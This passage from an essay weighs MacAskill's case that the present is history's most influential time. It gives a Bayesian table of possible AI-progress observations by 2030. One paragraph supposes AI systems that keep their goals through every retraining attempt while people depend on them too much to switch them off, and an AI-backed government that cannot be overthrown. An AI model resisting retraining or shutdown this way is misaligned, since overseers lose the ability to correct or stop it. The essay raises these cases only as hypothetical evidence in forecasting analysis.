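This evidence is useful because it tests the reasoning as well as the conclusion. But MacAskill regretted not keeping a formal record, and he named only successes. Many engineers who understood self-driving cars very well wrongly predicted that they would be common by 2020, and a fair score would have to include those predictions. MacAskill also acknowledged that superforecasters mostly did not share his new views.

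His other reasons were about AI itself. By 2025, researchers had tests of how well AI could do machine-learning research, and good data on the growth of computing power and training efficiency. He also argued that the next five to ten years would be special because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. That is a better argument than a general feeling of acceleration because it gives a reason to expect more progress in this decade than in later ones. It also gives a reason to expect progress to slow once investment can't grow so fast, if AI has fallen short by then.

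All of this supports the claim that AI will soon cause very fast change. It bears less directly on MacAskill's original question of whether anyone later will be able to do more good than people today. His argument that later generations will know more still applies, unless AI locks in values before they can use that knowledge.

### What to look for by 2030

Suppose you start with a 15% probability that AI will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution by 2050. The table shows how some possible observations by the end of 2030 might change that probability. The percentages in the second and third columns are guesses, which you can replace with your own.

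| Observation by the end of 2030 | Chance if the change is coming | Chance if it is not | Bayes factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output per hour grows by at least 5% a year for three years | 25% | 0.5% | 50 | 90% |
| AI repeatedly invents training methods as good as the best human ones | 80% | 20% | 4 | 41% |
| Productivity growth is still about 2% | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 9% |
| AI improves no faster than in 2024, despite heavy spending | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 3% |

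Very fast productivity growth would be nearly conclusive evidence of a turning point, while ordinary growth would lower the probability only a little, since many of the possible revolutions would start after 2030. The three-year condition matters because productivity can jump for a year after a recession. The rows are not independent, so multiplying all the factors together would be a mistake.

Agreeing on such tests now would help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. By 2030 it may be easier to count what AI has produced, such as new drugs that passed trials, than to find an exam it can't pass.

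The same observations would add less to the probability that this is the most important time ever. If a change on this scale has a 1 in 10 chance of being the most important of all, then raising the probability of the change from 15% to 90% raises the probability that this is the most important time from 1.5% to 9%. A higher probability would require evidence that later generations could not undo or outdo what happens now.

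A government that used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow could be strong enough evidence to outweigh the base rate. So could AI systems whose goals stayed the same through every attempt to retrain them, especially if people depended on those systems too much to switch them off. A disaster that nearly killed everyone would support Parfit's version of the claim, but only if people then found a way to make later risks much smaller.

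The probability that our era is history's turning point should fall if governments and companies routinely replace powerful AI systems, or if several rival countries keep up with one another and none can impose its values on the rest. It should also fall if the largest decisions still seem to lie ahead. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* suggests that these could include founding a world government and settling other solar systems, which people might divide up by auction, a lawless race or war.

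Four years is too short to show that anything is permanent. The American constitution has been in force for 237 years, which is good evidence that it will survive the next ten but almost none that it will survive a million. An AI-backed government that took power in 2028 would have only a two-year record by 2030, so anyone who called it permanent would have to argue from how it worked.
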